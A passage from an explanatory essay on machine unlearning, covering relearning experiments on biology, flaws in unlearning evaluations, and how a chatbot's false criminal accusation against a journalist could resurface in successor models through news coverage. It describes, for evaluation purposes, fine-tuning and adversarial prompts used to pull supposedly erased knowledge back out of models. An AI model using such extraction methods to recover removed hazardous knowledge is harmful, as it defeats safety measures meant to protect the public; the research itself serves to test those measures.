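If an unlearned model retains traces of the material, it should relearn that material faster than a model that never trained on it would learn it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for all of biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, some with biology articles and some without. They then removed biology from one of the models trained on those articles, using RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a topic. Finally, they trained every model on an equal mix of biology and other text and counted the steps each took to predict biology as well as a model that had trained on everything.

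| Model | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 350 | 92 million |

All the models could learn biology from the new text, so the useful comparison is how many training steps each needed. The most strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and the unlearned model only a seventh as many, which means the unlearned model had kept a large head start. A model trained with the paper's own method, which steers what the model learns about biology into a few reserved weights and then sets those weights to zero, also needed 350 steps.

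This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for changing the training text instead of the finished model. But it concerns a whole domain, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted biology text and didn't test particular facts. A model needs millions of tokens to learn biology from nothing, so a head start saves a lot of training. Marrick's false association formed from only 310 pages. A model trained without her reports might learn it from a few hundred new ones, in which case leaving out the originals would have helped her much less.

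### When the test teaches the answer

Relearning tests train a model before testing what it knows, so the knowledge may have come from that training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, demonstrated the problem with Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors because it was released before TOFU existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained the model on 100 to 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on authors it had never encountered rose significantly. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave the answers away, so a model could seem to remember facts it had never learned.

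The results also depended on arbitrary choices of text format and scoring method. Models generally relearned from fewer examples when the new text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. Some models recovered their old accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers.

Adversarial prompts, which some researchers use to extract erased knowledge without any training, raise the same doubt. Feng and colleagues calculated that 100 freely chosen tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information:

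100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

A prompt that appears to extract answers from a model could, in principle, contain those answers itself. Specifying the right answers to 55% of a biology test with 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits. A prompt of this kind raised the accuracy of an ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8% on that test.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every experiment. Yoon and colleagues counted only exact full names, and patterns in multiple-choice questions can't teach a model that a particular man is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. In Kodama's networks, the weights themselves contained the information needed to recover what had been removed. Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which five harmless examples raised an unlearned model's score on the biology test from 29.9% to 62.4%. Five examples can't have taught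 it hundreds of answers, though they may have restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

The problem would be acute for Marrick, because the question about her has only two answers. If a company trains a corrected model on court reports and then asks whether a court ever convicted her, the model may answer yes simply because the reports contained so many convictions. To check for this, the company could ask the same question about invented people, and it could give the same extra training to a small model that was never trained on her byline. A return of the false answer would point to a trace of the old association only if it were specific to Marrick and stronger in the corrected model than in the small one.

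### New articles about the old mistake

The association could return in a third way, through a successor model, even if no trace of it remains in the current one. The successor starts with random weights, so it inherits neither the old association nor the edit that corrected it. Its output about Marrick will depend on its training corpus, which will have changed by then. The possibility that this revives the error is inferred from experiments on other kinds of text and has not been measured.

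Her ordinary reporting is one way the association could return. If a company excluded the 300 known reports by their web addresses, every report she has written since would still enter the training data. A rule that removes her byline from each new collection of text would cover those later reports.

News about the mistake itself is harder to deal with. Suppose the company has removed the 300 bylines, leaving ten pages that name her beside crimes and twenty that describe her as a reporter. Then 60 articles, all sympathetic to her, cover the chatbot's error under headlines like "Chatbot calls reporter Tilda Marrick a convicted fraudster". Each article both names her beside a crime and describes her as a reporter, so the counts rise to 70 and 80. Before the coverage, twice as many pages described her job as linked her with crime. Now the numbers are almost equal.

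Something like this has probably happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. No known text linked him to a murder until ChatGPT did, but noyb's complaint quoted the false answer in full, and news sites reported it. Future models will therefore have source documents for an association the original model made up.

Whether a model learns the accusation or the correction from such articles probably depends on how they are written. Models in the Copperton experiment barely learned to distinguish "is" from "is not" when trained on short, direct statements, and a headline is that kind of statement. But a decent article about Marrick would explain that she covered the trial, name the person the court convicted, and describe how the chatbot confused them. That is much closer to the varied, indirect text from which models did learn the right relation. Such an article would also be the clearest statement of the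 truth about her in the corpus, and far better evidence than 300 bylines.

A company therefore shouldn't automatically delete the coverage or use token-level filtering to hide her name in it. It would do better to keep the full explanations and leave out bare headlines, link lists and copied chatbot answers, which repeat the accusation without the context. This is still a guess until somebody compares models trained with and without such articles.

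This kind of return would take months because it requires a new training run, whereas the claims about Bernklau came back after three days. A company checking for the accusation against Marrick should therefore repeat its questions about her, with retrieval switched off, each time it trains the current model further and before it releases a successor. If further training has undone the old edit, the company can apply a new one. If a new model has learned the accusation from the coverage, the company will need to look at the articles as well.
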